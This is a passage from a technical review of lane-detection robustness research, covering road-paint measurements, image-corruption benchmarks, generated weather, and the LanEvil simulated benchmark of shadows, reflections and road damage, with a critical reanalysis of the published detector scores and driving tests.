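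A statistical model based on these measurements, the car's speed and the ambient light correctly predicted whether the system had found the line in 92% to 98% of cases. One extra unit of contrast multiplied the odds of detection by about 1.7, while one extra unit of retroreflectivity (1 mcd) barely changed them. The researchers concluded that contrast matters more. But the near-zero effect per mcd is weak evidence that retroreflectivity is unimportant, because one mcd is a tiny step when Norway requires at least 100 or 150 mcd, depending on traffic. If each extra mcd multiplied the odds by 1.01, 100 of them would multiply the odds by 2.7.

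Speed was the strongest predictor, with a threshold of 56 to 57 km/h. The researchers attribute this to the instrument, which collects more readings per second when the car moves faster. Another possible explanation is that the warning system was switched off at low speed. Shaon, Orlova and Jackson (2024), in *Automated Vehicle and Pavement Marking Evaluation in Connecticut*, report that the systems in their test cars became active only at 38 miles per hour (about 61 km/h). If the Norwegian car had a similar limit, it missed some lines more because it was driving slowly on county roads than because the paint was faint.

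*Using ADAS to Future-Proof Roads* also summarises an earlier Swedish test by Lundkvist and Fors, who used a Volvo S80. On primary roads, its warning system detected about 99% of markings by day, wet or dry, and on dry nights. On wet nights it detected 92%. On secondary roads it detected only 80% even by day, which Lundkvist and Fors attributed to worn or dirty paint. A low sun cut detection to as little as 50%.

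Several studies propose a minimum contrast. The table puts their values on a common scale and adds the Austrian result for structured lines on a wet night with glare. The Weber value of 2.0 comes from a 2017 conference paper by Carlson and Poorsartep, which Certad and colleagues cite with some doubt.

| Value | As reported | Contrast ratio | Michelson contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson and Poorsartep, minimum | Weber, above 2.0 | 3 | 0.50 |
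| Sweden, minimum at night | Weber, 3 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Norway, freeway at night | ratio, 2.74 | 2.7 | 0.47 |
| Norway, county roads at night | ratio, 8 | 8 | 0.78 |
| Austria, 87% detection | Michelson, 0.08 | 1.2 | 0.08 |

The Norwegian values differ by a factor of almost three for the same car, and the Austrian system worked far below all the proposed minimums. Part of the reason is that the Norwegian laser measured the light returned from a spot 1.5 metres ahead of the car, while the Austrian values come from a camera image that includes glare and reflections. For now, no contrast value can serve as a general pass mark.

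US studies of production cars found smaller effects. In *Assessing Pavement Markings for Automated Vehicle Readiness*, a 2024 study for the Minnesota Department of Transportation, Pike, Shirinzad and colleagues tested markings on a closed course, on a special stretch of road and at 37 sites around Minneapolis. They used four 2022 cars and a Mobileye camera system, which reported its confidence and how far ahead it could follow a line. It could follow brighter markings further. Old markings did slightly worse than fresh ones, and sun glare always lowered detection. A black stripe painted after each white dash helped. Six-inch lines did no better than 4-inch lines at night and, to the researchers' surprise, did worse by day on the closed course. Shaon and colleagues describe earlier tests in which 6-inch tape improved detection on wet roads in daylight, so width may matter mainly when the line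 is already hard to see.

In Connecticut, Shaon and colleagues compared the dashboard displays of production cars with measurements of the paint, before and after repainting. They found no apparent link between detection and the paint's retroreflectivity, width, colour or contrast. The cars detected lines only 3 inches wide and lines with retroreflectivity of 50 to 100 mcd, close to the US minimum of 50 for roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more. But blurry video, GPS errors and changes to the construction schedule left usable comparisons for only five of the eight cars, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect.

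The findings are consistent if paint quality matters little until the line is nearly invisible, as it is on a wet road in glare or after years of wear. Both US studies also found errors that better paint would not prevent and contrast measurements would not predict, because cars mistook other real features for their own lane line. In Connecticut, cars reported a pavement joint and a raised curb as lane markings. In Minnesota, some cars tried to follow dotted guide lines meant for traffic turning at a junction.

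### Corruptions computed from clear images

Measuring paint on real roads is slow, and the weather rarely cooperates. A cheaper method is to take clear images and degrade them by formula. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, established the usual form of such a test for image classifiers. They altered the test photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, in 15 ways:

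- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital effects: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption has five severity levels, so one photograph yields 75 test images. Classifiers are not supposed to train on these corruptions, because the aim is to measure their performance on corruptions absent from their training data.

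Averaging the raw error rates would let the hardest corruptions dominate the result. The benchmark therefore divides each total by that of a fixed reference model, the early neural network AlexNet. If E(s, c) is a model's error rate at severity s of corruption c, then

corruption error for c = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] of the tested model ÷ [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] of AlexNet.

The mean corruption error is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions, usually given as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. A second version subtracts each model's error on clean images from its error on corrupted images before dividing, so it measures the error that corruption adds.

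One could apply the formula to lane detection by replacing the error rate with 100 minus F1 and AlexNet with an old detector such as SCNN. Suppose that a new detector's errors at the five levels of fog are 10, 15, 20, 30 and 45, and the old one's are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. The totals are 120 and 200, so the corruption error is 60%. If their errors on clean images are 8 and 18, fog adds totals of 80 and 110 across the five levels, and the relative version of the formula gives 73%. The relative figure is higher because much of the new detector's advantage in fog was already present on clean images.

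Some corruptions don't suit lane images. Elastic stretching leaves a classifier's label correct, because a stretched cat is still a cat, but it moves lane lines. CULane counts a vertical line as wrong if it is more than 10 pixels off, so correct detections can be marked wrong unless the tester moves the labels in the same way. Blur also affects lane lines unevenly, since a blur a few pixels wide can erase the distant part of a line and hardly affect the part near the car.

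Artificial darkness typically dims the paint and the road by the same factor, so the contrast between them doesn't change. In the appendix to *RESBev* (2026), a paper on models that map a car's surroundings from above, the "dark" corruption multiplies every pixel by 0.85, 0.325 or 0.3, depending on severity. The factor cancels in all three measures of contrast. For example, multiplying by 0.3 turns paint at a brightness of 0.6 on asphalt at 0.2 into 0.18 on 0.06, and the Michelson contrast is still 0.5. On the wet Austrian road at night, with glare, the contrast was only between 0.02 and 0.08, so a detector that copes well with artificial darkness can still lose the line on a real wet night.

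Fog formulas are closer to the physics. In the standard scattering model, the brightness of each pixel becomes

foggy brightness = t × clear brightness + (1 − t) × A,

where A is the brightness of the fog and t is the share of light that gets through, which falls with distance. With t = 0.5 and A = 0.8, the same paint and asphalt become 0.7 and 0.5, and their Michelson contrast falls from 0.5 to 0.17. To apply this properly, the tester needs to know how far away each pixel is. A uniform veil over the whole image would wash out nearby lines too much and distant ones too little.

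Severity levels are also somewhat arbitrary. In *RESBev*, the second and third levels of darkness are almost identical, so averaging over the levels counts nearly the same test twice. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a driving dataset with 12 corruptions at five levels, shows that the steps are not equally visible across corruptions, so level 3 of one may have little in common with level 3 of another. A baseline model for tracking image degradation followed the levels fairly well for underexposure (correlation 0.77), but not for JPEG compression (0.09) or sensor noise (−0.16).

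The most important limitation of these tests as predictors of resistance to deceptive markings is that most of the corruptions affect the whole image. Blur softens every edge, including the edges of shadows, so it might make a false line less convincing. A fence shadow affects only part of the road and leaves the real paint sharp, so a good score under blur is little evidence that a detector would ignore the shadow.

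Computed corruptions can also be used in closed-loop tests, which show whether errors accumulate as the car moves, something tests on single images can't do. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) applied noise, blur, weather and distortion at five levels to the camera images of a simulated car. It tested DAVE-2, a model that turns images directly into steering, while an expert driving program recorded what the correct steering would have been. Because DAVE-2 doesn't output lane lines, the results can't show which line a lane detector would lose.

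Zhang and colleagues point out that corruption benchmarks for lane detection are still scarce, and that the corruptions in general driving benchmarks are not tailored to lanes. They ran a small test of their own to check a defence that trains detectors on difficult examples. They applied weather effects, blur, changes in brightness and contrast, noise, JPEG compression and sensor faults to the images. With the defence, LaneATT's accuracy stayed between about 74% and 88%. On several corruptions, including snow and Gaussian blur, it was one or two points higher than with the other defences they tried.

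This test supports only the conclusion that training against illusions did not make LaneATT collapse under ordinary corruptions. Zhang and colleagues give no clean score for the defended detector alongside these results, so the corruptions' effect on its accuracy is unknown. An undefended LaneATT averages 78.85% on the benchmark's clean images, but that is below the top of the range, so it can't replace the missing score. The accuracy figures also don't show whether blur or noise made the detector report extra lines.

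### Recorded, generated and simulated weather compared

Recorded images are more realistic than artificial ones but give a tester less control. How far to trust the labels on artificial images depends on how the images were made.

| Kind of test | Realism | Control | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving, such as BDD100K and FoggyLane | Real roads and cameras | Little: the tester takes the weather as it comes | People draw them and must guess where lines are hidden |
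| Closed course, as in Certad and colleagues | Real paint, camera and water, but few scenes | Good: the tester sets the rain and glare | Markings lie at known places |
| Full simulation, as in Gamerdinger and colleagues | Depends on the simulator and its map | Almost complete | Exact, even under snow |
| Generated weather, as in *HG-Lane* | Convincing to people | Same scene with and without the weather, but no severity levels | Copied from the clear image, so wrong if the generator moves or removes a line |
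| Computed corruption | Often crude | Exact strength on the same scene | Copied, and exact unless the corruption moves pixels |

*HG-Lane* is especially useful here because it tests the same type of detector on both generated and real weather. Its text-prompted image model starts from an edge map of a clear CULane image, with the edges strengthened where lane labels coincide with paint-coloured pixels. The map keeps the lines in place while the model redraws the scene in snow, rain or fog. For night and dusk, a second step adjusts the light and colour. When the researchers reversed the two steps, lane lines disappeared from the images but their labels remained. CLRNet trained on those images had an overall F1 of 62.56, compared with 88.49 for the correct order.

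Twenty people rated the final images at 4.15 out of 5 for realism. The researchers then collected and labelled 200 real images for each of the five conditions. The table compares CLRNet's F1 scores after training on original CULane images alone and after training on a set that included generated weather.

| Condition | CULane training: generated test | CULane training: real test | Weather training: generated test | Weather training: real test |
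|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 51.79 | 35.41 | 84.88 | 55.65 |
| Rain | 71.48 | 74.78 | 85.30 | 77.58 |
| Fog | 58.31 | 50.00 | 85.38 | 65.57 |
| Night | 62.67 | 22.47 | 91.59 | 60.02 |
| Dusk | 75.62 | 20.77 | 91.99 | 69.31 |

With training on CULane alone, dusk was the easiest of the five conditions in the generated images but the hardest in the real photographs. The ranking from the generated images was therefore wrong, even though they had scored well for realism. The 200 real photographs may also be harder for other reasons, such as a different camera or region. CLRNet's published score on CULane's own night images is 75.37, far above the 22.47 here, which suggests that darkness was not the only problem.

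Training on generated weather helped on real roads in every condition. The gain was under 3 points on real rain, compared with nearly 14 on generated rain, and 20 points on real snow, compared with 33 on generated snow. When the training and test images come from the same generator, part of the improvement probably comes from learning that generator's style.

The researchers also tried removing the weather from real images before detection. In rain, CLRNet's F1 was 74.78 without treatment and at most 74.86 with it. The better of two programs raised F1 from 35.41 to 37.21 in snow and from 50.00 to 53.20 in fog. Training on generated weather helped much more in snow and fog, which suggests that making an image look cleaner recovers little of the missing evidence about the lane.

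## LanEvil: simulated shadows, reflections and road damage

The tests of weather, wear and image noise mostly make lane lines harder to see. LanEvil covers roads where the paint is in good condition but a shadow, a crack, a reflection or another road user interferes with it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built it in CARLA, the simulator that Gamerdinger and colleagues used for their snow scenes. LanEvil++, the July 2026 version, adds two detectors, tests of vision-language models and further driving tests. Its image counts match the original's in every group and its scores for the five older detectors are identical, so it is not an independent check on the first paper.

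### One scene, one changed factor

Zhang and colleagues describe a road environment with three components: fixed things such as the road surface and barriers (S), moving things such as cars and pedestrians (X), and conditions such as light and weather (C). The simulated camera, R, turns them into an image:

clean image = R(S, X, C).

To create an illusion, the researchers change one component and keep the other two. Tire marks alter the road surface, for example, so the altered image is R(S′, X, C). A low sun behind a fence alters the conditions, which gives R(S, X, C′). Building a scene takes four steps:

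1. The researchers model a common road layout, such as a T-junction or an uphill stretch.
2. They add the illusion by changing an object's appearance, adding an object or moving the light source.
3. They place the other objects and the traffic.
4. A simulated car drives a preset route while a camera at its front records images of 1280 by 720 pixels.

Annotators then draw the lane lines by hand. Two groups label each image separately, and a third reviews the average of their labels. CARLA stores the position of every lane, so labels can also be calculated. Hu, Hudson and colleagues (2022) did this in *Sim-to-Real Domain Adaptation for Lane Detection and Classification in Autonomous Driving* by shifting the centre of each lane sideways by half its width. But they had to leave out two of CARLA's towns because the calculated lines didn't match the visible ones. Hand labelling avoids this problem,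 although annotators have to guess the line's position where a truck covers it.

The scenes include five kinds of setting, nine types of lane line, nine types of road and twelve weather presets. According to LanEvil's *Detailed explanation of the dataset*, each basic illusion comes with one clean recording and 2 to 10 altered ones, and each recording has 50 to 300 consecutive frames. The 50,292 test images divide as follows.

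| Group | Clean images | Altered images | Altered images per clean image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | 2,600 | 2,600 | 1.0 |
| Traffic obstruction | 5,000 | 10,000 | 2.0 |
| Shadow | 2,051 | 6,441 | 3.1 |
| Reflection | 4,600 | 17,000 | 3.7 |
| Total | 14,251 | 36,041 | 2.5 |

Reflection accounts for 47% of the altered images and shadow for 18%, so an average over all of them depends most on reflections. The test images also come from only 94 scenes, with about 535 images per scene, and consecutive frames look much alike. The number of scenes is therefore more relevant than the number of images for judging whether a difference between detectors could be chance.

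A separate training set has 40,000 images with none of the designed illusions. The main experiment therefore tests detectors on difficulties absent from their training data, as the corruption benchmark of Hendrycks and Dietterich does. A manufacturer that trains on shadowed roads might see smaller drops in performance than LanEvil reports.

### Fourteen types, of which eight imitate a line

Zhang and colleagues group the illusions by their source in the scene. The last column of this table shows whether each one looks like a lane line or only makes the real line harder to see, based on the paper's descriptions.

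| Group | Type | What appears in the image | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | Road crack | Single cracks along or across the road, up to a dense mesh | Imitates |
| Road damage | Road repair | Patched asphalt, sometimes in long strips | Imitates |
| Road damage | Tire marks | Skid marks from emergency braking or a collision | Imitates |
| Road damage | Guard rail | A rail that a detector may take for the edge line | Imitates |
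| Traffic obstruction | Pedestrian | People in front of the markings | Hides |
| Traffic obstruction | Vehicle | Vehicles in front of the markings | Hides |
| Traffic obstruction | Bicycle | Bicycles in front of the markings | Hides |
| Shadow | Streetlight | The long shadow of a lamp post under a low sun | Imitates |
| Shadow | Fence | Long fence shadows under a low sun | Imitates |
| Shadow | Rail | Bright stripes where light passes through a railing | Imitates |
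| Shadow | Wire | Shadows of power lines, with lighter gaps between them | Imitates |
| Reflection | Sunlight | Glare from ahead, stronger on a wet road | Hides |
| Reflection | Streetlight | White or yellow lamplight on the road at night | Both |
| Reflection | Vehicle | Light reflected from the surfaces of other vehicles | Hides |

The sorting is rough, because a dense mesh of cracks doesn't look much like a lane line, and a shadow that falls across real paint also darkens it. Still, the table shows that LanEvil's overall score can't be used to measure resistance to false lines, because most of the altered images show reflections or traffic, which mainly hide the paint.

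The railing shadows come closest to a deliberate deception. The researchers adjusted the angle of the light until the bright stripes closely resembled lane markings in colour and shape. They judged the likeness by eye and did not search for the angle that most harmed a detector, so the stripes are not optimised adversarial markings. But because the angle was chosen for this likeness, LanEvil probably overstates the damage from a typical railing shadow.

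Zhang and colleagues chose the types partly from US and British crash databases, which list shadows, dazzling reflections and blocked views among the causes of accidents. They also considered how often each feature appears in large driving datasets and how often OpenPilot's lane perception failed. But crash records mostly concern human drivers, and different things may mislead a lane detector. Low sun probably affects both, but few people would mistake a power line's shadow for a lane marking.

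*Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) reports that lane-keeping systems in production cars failed mainly because of faded markings, low contrast between paint and road, and sharp curves. Faded markings were especially harmful when combined with poor light, bad weather or complex roads. LanEvil's fourteen types don't include faded paint, so the benchmark supplements tests of worn markings but can't replace them.

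### What seven detectors lost

Zhang and colleagues trained seven detectors from scratch on the clean training set. Six had already been tested on CULane: SCNN, UFLD, LaneATT, BezierLaneNet, GANet and CLRNet. The seventh, LaneFormer, is a 2022 detector that uses a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of an image to one another. The results below are for the smallest version of each detector tested. Larger versions tended to have higher scores and smaller drops in score.

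Scoring follows the TuSimple rules, and the 85% threshold determines which lines count as found for F1. On average, the illusions lowered accuracy by 5.27 points and F1 by 10.49 points.

The 85% rule helps explain why F1 falls about twice as far as accuracy. Suppose the detector correctly places 35 of a line's 40 labelled points, or 87.5%. If a shadow makes it misplace two more, the share falls to 82.5%. Accuracy on that line drops by only 5 percentage points, but in calculating F1, the line now counts as missed and the detector's misplaced version of it counts as a false line.

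This table gives the plain average drop across the seven detectors for each group. The paper reports only two of these eight averages, the accuracy drops for shadow and road damage. The other six come from averaging the drops in its results table.

| Group | Mean accuracy drop | Mean F1 drop |
|---|---|---|
| Road damage | 2.59 | 3.92 |
| Traffic obstruction | 2.96 | 7.20 |
| Shadow | 7.20 | 12.80 |
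| Reflection | 6.95 | 13.39 |

Shadow and reflection are best treated as about equally harmful, and both as much worse than road damage. Zhang and colleagues call shadow the most harmful group, which is true by accuracy, but reflection is worse by F1. The accuracy result also depends on one detector, BezierLaneNet, which loses 9.54 points to shadow and 5.87 to reflection. Five of the other six detectors lose more to reflection, and without BezierLaneNet the mean accuracy drops are 6.81 points for shadow and 7.13 for reflection.

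Something besides resemblance to a lane line evidently affects how far F1 falls. Road damage and shadow both consist of types that imitate lane lines, yet shadow lowers F1 by more than three times as much. Shadows may do more harm because they cover more of the road and dim the paint they fall on. The group averages can't show whether this is right, because they mix very different types. The place to look for an answer would be LanEvil's *Evaluation results of 5 LD models*, which breaks down the five older detectors' results by type and severity.

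Accuracy falls further for shadow than for any other group, so the detectors must be missing real lines or placing them wrongly, perhaps by bending a line towards the shadow. Extra lines can't explain the drop, because they don't affect accuracy. The detectors may report extra lines too, but neither paper gives a count of false lines.

### Why matched scenes matter

LaneATT's results show what goes wrong without matched clean images. Its accuracy in each group is as follows.

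| Group | Clean | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | 78.66 | 76.23 | 2.43 |
| Traffic obstruction | 75.84 | 73.18 | 2.66 |
| Shadow | 86.07 | 79.48 | 6.59 |
| Reflection | 78.93 | 71.33 | 7.59 |

Shadows lower LaneATT's score by more than six points. But the scenes in the shadow group happen to show easier roads, so LaneATT still scores higher on the shadowed images than on the clean images of any other group. Someone who saw only the scores on altered images, as a user of CULane does, might conclude that shadows are the easiest condition.

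The 2,051 clean shadow images and 6,441 altered ones can't all be paired one to one, so the comparison is between recordings of the same scene, not strictly between pairs of images. If the annotators labelled the two versions separately, small differences between their labels could also add to the measured drop. Neither problem seems likely to explain a 13-point loss in F1.

### Which detector is most robust?

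The answer for shadows depends on the measure used. The relative drops in this table are calculated from the paper's F1 scores and do not appear in the paper itself.

| Detector | Clean F1 | F1 in shadow | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneFormer | 90.24 | 76.44 | 13.80 | 15% |
| GANet | 89.33 | 73.50 | 15.83 | 18% |
| CLRNet | 88.02 | 74.35 | 13.67 | 16% |
| LaneATT | 60.35 | 48.23 | 12.12 | 20% |
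| BezierLaneNet | 50.93 | 41.41 | 9.52 | 19% |
| SCNN | 49.42 | 34.92 | 14.50 | 29% |
| UFLD | 36.32 | 26.18 | 10.13 | 28% |

GANet has the largest absolute drop and SCNN the largest relative drop. BezierLaneNet looks the most robust by absolute drop, and LaneFormer by relative drop. GANet's score in shadow, 73.50, is still more than twice SCNN's 34.92.

The models rank differently again by accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report that GANet loses the most accuracy across all the illusions (7.53 points) and SCNN the least (4.05). Under shadow, SCNN loses less accuracy than GANet even in relative terms (7% against 10%). But SCNN's absolute drop in F1 under shadow is the second largest of the seven models, so it would be a mistake to call it robust based on its accuracy.

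The detectors rank almost the same on clean and shadowed images. Only GANet and CLRNet swap places, and they are less than a point apart in shadow. Similarly, in the 2017 CULane results, a detector's score on normal scenes was a good guide to its score in shadow. How well a detector finds lines in general seems to matter more here than any special resistance to illusions.

The results for the four weaker detectors are hard to interpret because these detectors do badly even on clean images. UFLD's clean F1 ranges from 25 to 36 across the four groups, so its small absolute drop is weak evidence of robustness. LaneFormer, GANet and CLRNet have a clean F1 above 80 in every group, so their results better show how illusions affect a detector that otherwise works.

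The "average" columns in the 2026 results are also a poor basis for comparing detectors, because they don't seem to be calculated the same way for all of them. Nearly all the averages for LaneFormer and CLRNet equal the plain mean of the four groups, but those for the five older detectors don't. For example, the plain mean of GANet's clean accuracy is 89.08, but the table gives 88.08. Weighting each group by its number of clean images gives about 88.2, so the older detectors' averages are probably weighted by image count, at least roughly.

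The inconsistency is large enough to affect the conclusions. In the printed averages, GANet loses 14.61 points of F1 and LaneFormer loses 10.43, a difference of about 4.2 points. With plain means for both, GANet loses 12.30 points and the difference falls to 1.9. GANet's clean accuracy also becomes higher than CLRNet's. CLRNet's printed clean F1 average of 83.40 seems to be a misprint, because its four groups average 83.90.

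The overall drops of 5.27 points in accuracy and 10.49 in F1 mix the two kinds of average. If every group has equal weight for every detector, the drops are about 4.9 and 9.3 points. The general finding still holds, but comparisons between detectors are more reliable within each group.

### Mild and severe illusions

Each illusion type has five severity levels, which vary properties such as light strength, how much of the scene objects cover, and pattern complexity. On average, the detectors lose 2.51 points of accuracy and 6.94 points of F1 at level 1, rising to 19.07 and 33.89 points at level 5. Their average F1 without illusions is about 62, so the strongest illusions cut it roughly in half.

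These figures also show that the headline average describes mostly mild illusions. Suppose that all five levels counted equally and that levels 2 to 4 did at least as much damage as level 1. The mean accuracy drop would then be at least

(4 × 2.51 + 19.07) ÷ 5 = 5.82 points,

which is more than the reported 5.27. The same calculation for F1 gives at least 12.33, compared with the reported 10.49. Level 5 must therefore have less than a fifth of the weight. Working backwards from the F1 figures, its share can be no more than about 13%.

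Letting mild illusions dominate may be reasonable for ordinary driving, if severe ones are rare on real roads. The level-5 result is more useful for predicting resistance to attack, but level 5 is only the strongest setting LanEvil used for each type, and LanEvil did not search for the most harmful shadow.

Real roads can also combine illusions, such as a fence shadow across old repairs. Zhang and colleagues tested GANet on all six pairings of their four illusion groups, with 100 images per pair. Accuracy fell by 8.3 to 9.4 points, with an average of 8.9. Single illusions lowered GANet's accuracy by about 7.5 points on average, so the team concludes that combinations do moderately more damage.

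The comparison is unreliable because the pairs come from different scenes. Shadow and reflection together lower GANet's score by 9.2 points, but in the main test shadow alone lowers it by 9.58 and reflection alone by 10.02. Since adding a second illusion is unlikely to help the detector, the small test probably used different scenes or severity levels. Testing each illusion separately on the same 100 images would show whether the effects add up.

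### Training on the regions that mislead a detector

Zhang and colleagues also tried to reduce the drops. Their method starts with images on which a detector's accuracy is below the dataset's average. For each image, it computes an attention map, which estimates how much each part influenced the output. It then cuts out regions that had a strong influence but don't overlap a real lane line, and blends them into training images. The 2026 version, AAM++, also cuts out regions that had little influence.

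The method is meant to teach the detector that such patterns can appear on a road without being lane lines. It raised accuracy for LaneATT and UFLD by an average of 4.23 points, compared with 1.24 for the other training methods tested. The first version had raised it by 3.76 points.

It is unclear how far this would carry over to unfamiliar illusions. If the hard examples include LanEvil's own shadows and cracks, the detector was trained on parts of its test. The size of the gain is also hard to check against the paper's other results. When the researchers varied the method's settings, LaneATT reached almost 90% accuracy and an F1 of 84. The undefended LaneATT averages 78.85% accuracy and an F1 of 53.80 on clean images. A 4-point gain can't explain that difference, so the two experiments probably used different images or different versions of the detector.

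### Do simulated roads resemble real ones?

All these drops come from a simulator, and Zhang and colleagues checked its realism in several ways. In one check, they trained LaneATT on LanEvil's clean images and tested it on real photographs from TuSimple, CULane and LLAMAS (whose labels come from maps). The table compares its F1 with that of a LaneATT trained on the matching real dataset, and with that of a third version trained further on 100 real images.

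| Real test set | Trained on real images | Trained on LanEvil | LanEvil plus 100 real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuSimple | 96.77 | 91.56 | 94.23 |
| CULane | 76.68 | 69.32 | 73.98 |
| LLAMAS | 93.74 | 89.15 | 92.58 |

The loss from training in simulation is more than 7 points on CULane, though the 2026 paper describes it as a minor 2–5%. These are still good results for a detector that had never trained on a real road, and 100 real photographs recovered at least half of the loss in every case.

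Earlier experiments with the same simulator found a wider gap. Gebele, Stuhr and Haselberger (2022), in *CARLANE*, trained UFLD on 24,000 CARLA images and tested it on TuSimple. Its accuracy was 87.43%, compared with 94.97% after training on real images. The difference was much larger for whole lines: the model trained in simulation missed 23% of them, against 4% for the model trained on real images, and 34% of the lines it reported were wrong, against 18%. These rates give F1 scores of about 71 and 88, a loss of about 17 points, compared with 5 for LanEvil on TuSimple. According to *Datasets for Lane Detection in Autonomous Driving*, CARLANE was still the only lane dataset in 2025 that paired simulated and real images for such tests.

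Hu and colleagues found an even wider gap, with 82.60% accuracy on TuSimple after training on CARLA images and 95.38% after training on real ones. They used 3,268 simulated images to match the size of TuSimple's training set, and accuracy generally rose when they added more. LanEvil's 40,000 training images may therefore explain part of its better result. The choice of detector may also explain part of it, since both earlier teams used UFLD and Zhang and colleagues used LaneATT.

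Hu and colleagues also tried to make the simulated images more realistic by using a network to translate them into the style of real photographs. Accuracy fell to about 78%. In the translated images, lane markings hardly stood out from the road. This suggests that an image can look realistic overall even if the few pixels showing paint are wrong.

The gap also depends on the task. *WorkIng* (2026) tested models that plan a car's path through highway work zones. Models trained only on CARLA images planned paths that were 7 to 9 metres off on real recordings, about ten times the error of models trained on real data. Adding simulated images to the real training data, however, reduced the error by 7–15%. Planning a path is harder than finding lines, so the result doesn't contradict LanEvil's, but it is a reason not to assume that CARLA images can replace real ones.

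In the reverse test, detectors trained on real images did much worse. LaneATT's F1 on LanEvil's test set was 48.34 after training on TuSimple, 55.98 after CULane and 58.26 after LLAMAS. Additional training on LanEvil's clean images raised these scores to 62.92, 68.41 and 66.95, and lowered the scores on the detectors' own real test sets by only 0.5 to 1.4 points. These small losses mainly show that the additional training didn't undo the earlier training, though Zhang and colleagues take them as a sign that the simulated images are close to real ones. The gains of 9 to 15 points mean that LanEvil differs from the real datasets in ways that affect the scores, whether in appearance, layout or labelling.

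Road layout probably accounts for some of that difference. A small LaneATT trained on LanEvil's clean images has an F1 of 53.80 on clean test images from the same simulator, yet a larger version trained the same way reaches 91.56 on real TuSimple photographs. The larger network alone is unlikely to explain the gap. TuSimple shows highways in good weather, while LanEvil includes T-junctions, hills and sharp turns.

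These training experiments don't directly test whether LanEvil's illusions are realistic, because its training images contain no designed shadows, reflections or damage. If a detector trained on those images works on real roads, that shows only that the simulated asphalt, paint and perspective are similar enough to real ones. A simulated fence shadow could still be too sharp, too dark or too regular.

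Zhang and colleagues then tested how natural the images look by showing 100 people 150 images from LanEvil and 150 real ones, each for three seconds, and asking for a rating from 1 to 5. The simulated images averaged 3.89 and the real ones 3.98. That even real photographs scored below 4 suggests that people used the scale cautiously or judged things other than realism, such as image quality. Three seconds is also too short to examine details such as the edge of a shadow. The generated weather in *HG-Lane* also looked natural to people, but it misrepresented which conditions were hardest for a detector.

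### The same illusions in 1,400 photographs

The most direct evidence about the illusions comes from real photographs, which only the 2024 paper describes. Zhang and colleagues mounted a camera on a vehicle and drove the same highway and city routes at different times of day and in different weather. From the recordings they picked 1,400 images that together show all fourteen types of illusion, along with frames of the corresponding scenes without illusions. Annotators labelled all the images by hand. The researchers then tested a LaneATT detector trained on TuSimple. The table compares its accuracy drops with those in simulation, both for LaneATT and for the average of the paper's five detectors.

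| Group | Real photographs, LaneATT | Simulation, LaneATT | Simulation, mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | 7.48 | 2.43 | 2.49 |
| Traffic obstruction | 8.61 | 2.66 | 2.88 |
| Shadow | 13.55 | 6.59 | 7.39 |
| Reflection | 12.84 | 7.59 | 6.81 |

The simulator's main result, that shadow and reflection hurt lane detection far more than road damage and traffic do, also holds for the photographs. Shadow is slightly more harmful than reflection in the photographs, as it is in the five-detector average, but LaneATT itself loses more to reflection in simulation. A difference of 0.7 points on a few hundred photographs is too small to show which is worse.

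All the drops are larger in the photographs, by a factor of 1.7 for reflection and about 3 for road damage and traffic. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect is even stronger in the real world. That may be right, but the tests also differed in other ways. The photograph test used a larger version of LaneATT trained on TuSimple's fair-weather highways, so city streets and wet roads were also unfamiliar to it. The clean and altered photographs come from different drives, so traffic and light could differ between them too. The researchers also selected the photographs by hand and were likely to pick clear examples of the illusions, whereas the simulated average consists mostly of mild cases.

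A fairer comparison would test the same detector on both sets, with photographs chosen at random from all those that contain a shadow. It would also report the accuracy on the clean photographs, which the 2024 paper omits. LaneATT's drop of 13.55 points would be a relative loss of 14% if it scored 95% on the clean photographs, but 19% if it scored 70%.

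## LanEvil's driving tests and its tests of vision-language models

Image scores measure how many lane points a detector misplaces, but a car can stay on course despite many such errors and then crash because of one. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested driving software in LanEvil's scenes, first in simulation and later with model cars on a table-top road. They give no result on clean scenes for two of the five tests, so those two are much weaker evidence.

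| Test | What the figures count | Clean scenes | Scenes with illusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPilot, road damage only | Frames followed by a sideways deviation | Not reported | 92.31% |
| Apollo | Scenes in which it stopped | Not reported | 6 of 8 |
| LMDrive | Failures | 11.25% | 77.5% |
| JetBot model car | Completed runs | 32 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| LIMO model car | Completed runs | 23 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

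### Driving in simulation

OpenPilot drove a simulated Audi through eight LanEvil scenes five times each, with two scenes from each group of illusions. Each run started 5 to 10 metres before the illusion, with a speed limit of 45 miles per hour (about 20 metres per second). A run counted as a failure if the car moved more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds. This criterion comes from research on optimised road patches, which used 2.5 seconds as a driver's average reaction time.

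A car 2.13 metres wide in the middle of a 2.7-metre lane has 0.285 metres of room on each side, which equals the threshold, so the threshold suits a narrow local road. In a 3.6-metre highway lane, the same car has 0.735 metres on each side, which is the criterion used in highway tests of optimised markings.

In the tire-mark scene, OpenPilot misread the lane in nearly every frame and eventually hit a wall. Without a clean failure rate, though, it is hard to tell how much of the 92.31% the road damage caused. Lane-keeping systems wander a little anyway. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* treats a deviation of 0.25 metres from the lane centre as an anomaly, and only one above 0.65 metres, or a disengagement, as a critical failure. The paper also fits a line to the behaviour of production cars in bends:

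deviation in metres = 0.214 − 8.327 × curvature,

where curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the bend in metres, with a sign for its direction. By this formula, a bend with a radius of about 117 metres in one of the two directions already gives 0.285 metres. OpenPilot may hold bends better or worse than those cars, but LanEvil does include sharp turns, so some of its clean scenes might well have produced "failures" too.

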